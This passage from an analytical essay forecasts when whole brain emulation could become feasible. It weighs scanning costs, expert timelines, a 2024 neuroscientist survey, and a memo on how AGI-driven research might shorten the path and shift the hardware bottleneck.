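These dates could be wrong in either direction. Light penetrates only a little way into tissue, so microscopes may never be able to image the inside of a large living brain, whatever their data rate. But an emulation may not need a recording of every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues want methods that infer how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, all of which researchers can measure in a dead brain. Schons considers this promising but speculative. If it works, emulation will not have to wait for those recordings, and the cost of scanning will become the constraint.

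Scanning looks harder now than the 8% in the 2014 model implies. Sandberg gave scanning about ten years and no budget limit. Schons puts the first human wiring diagram at about $100 billion at current prices, even with nearly all the proofreading automated, and the 2026 memo puts an optimised microscope pipeline at about $4 billion. Both figures exceed the $1 billion that Sandberg allowed for the computer. For a human scan to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron must fall to one cent. That cost fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals, or tenfold roughly every 17 years. At that rate, it would take nearly 70 more years to reach one cent.

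That trend may soon end. Proofreading a mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours or more. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER, a program that checks the automated tracing of neurons, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, replacing scarce electron microscopes. Neither has yet produced a map of a whole mammalian brain.

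Schons gives dates for the whole pipeline. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human model to be generic, built from data on many people. Such a model would fall short of emulating one particular brain, which is the goal hardware projections use to estimate cost.

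In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated the same three to eight years for emulating the fly and zebrafish brains, and put human emulation a few decades away. It also said that gaps in the data could remain even with much more computing. Its article is weak corroboration because it describes the 2025 report, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote.

If emulation succeeds in small animals, hardware could become the obstacle again. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if the same methods work for both, a project with a fixed budget would have to wait 18 years after the mouse emulation at the fast price trend, or 40 years at the slow one. Schons expects the human project to spend at least ten times as much as the mouse project, but a tenfold larger budget would shorten the wait by only about a third.

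### Forecasts that include more than hardware

In 2019, Jun Igarashi expected that the exascale machines of the 2020s could run a spiking model on the scale of the human brain. His later paper, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), considers trends in cell-type classification, wiring diagrams and large-scale recordings of activity as well as supercomputing. It attributes the lack of a human simulation as of 2024 to both insufficient computing and insufficient measurements. It estimates that a cellular-level simulation of the whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later. These estimates are for simulations at the level of cells, so an emulation of one person would come later still.

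Neuroscientists are much less optimistic. *What are memories made of?* reports a survey that researchers emailed between August and October 2024 to memory specialists and people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 respondents, 33 were memory specialists and 230 finished the survey. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies a brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. It asked "by which year there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, mouse and human, and respondents gave a year for each of three levels of confidence.

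| Species | 10% confidence | 50% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each figure is the median answer. The human dates alone don't show which requirement the respondents doubted. But the median date for the worm was 2045, and hardware can't explain that, because a 1980s chip could run the worm's neurons. Two other answers also suggest doubts about something other than hardware. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory build an emulation from a preserved brain plus recordings from other members of the species, and the median rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same individual.

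The hardware dates are early compared with these answers. The last column shows how long before 2125, the survey's median date, a $1 billion project could buy the computer.

| Level of detail | Hardware date with $1 billion | Years before 2125 |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking, from measured runs | 2037–2051 | 74–88 |
| Electrophysiology | 2049–2077 | 48–76 |
| Metabolome | 2066–2116 | 9–59 |

The survey's median date is later than every hardware date in the table and much later than Sandberg assumed for neuroscience. On the reading of his assumptions used above, the neuroscience is ready after 2125 in fewer than one in a hundred runs of his model. If the respondents are right, and their doubts are about neuroscience, his model makes hardware the last requirement to be met far too often.

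The survey is limited evidence because its response rate was low, its answer options were coarse, and expertise in the brain doesn't come with a track record of forecasting technology a century ahead. Schons's date of the late 2040s and the survey's date of 2125 are best read as the two ends of the range of informed opinion, and the hardware dates for the electrophysiology level fall mostly between them.

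### If AI speeds up the science

None of these forecasts allows for AI that does much of the research itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers that case. It expects emulation to take decades without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If AGI existed, the memo estimates that three steps would remain, mostly one after another:

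1. Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
2. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with the living animal's would take 2 to 4 months, with more time for each failure.
3. Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain would take 2 to 4 months, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

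The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the best case, with around $10 billion spent on equipment, and more than a year as the more realistic estimate. Its opening summary gives "several years", so the memo's own estimates vary widely.

In this account, AI would make tracing and proofreading neurons almost free and would design better experiments and simulations, but it would not make chemicals soak into tissue faster or neurons mature sooner. A one-year human scan would still need about 16,000 microscopes and the work of 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. The hardest step is learning how synapses change over hours and days, because high-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so the same synapse can't be imaged twice. Nobody knows whether that would take a million measurements, costing about $100 million, or a hundred million measurements, costing $5 billion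 to $10 billion.

Schons is more doubtful about AI in the near term. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously but not to multiply gains across a pipeline of dozens of interdependent steps, where tissue and chemistry limit the speed. The memo accepts this for the period before AGI. The disagreement is about how capable the AI is, since a tool that proofreads images removes one bottleneck, while a system that can run the whole programme leaves only the physical waiting times. A commenter on the forum agreed with the memo's conclusion but gave no separate estimate of the dates.

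Faster science would also shrink the overshoot, because hardware would have less time to get cheaper. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. The central figure of 20,000 would cost about $900 million with servers and networking, which puts the overshoot at about 0.001, the bottom of Sandberg's hardware-limited range. Judging by the measured simulations, running in real time would take 1.5 million H100s, or $67 billion. If AI solved the neuroscience within the next few years, hardware could therefore be the last requirement to be met, unless the same AI made computing much cheaper.
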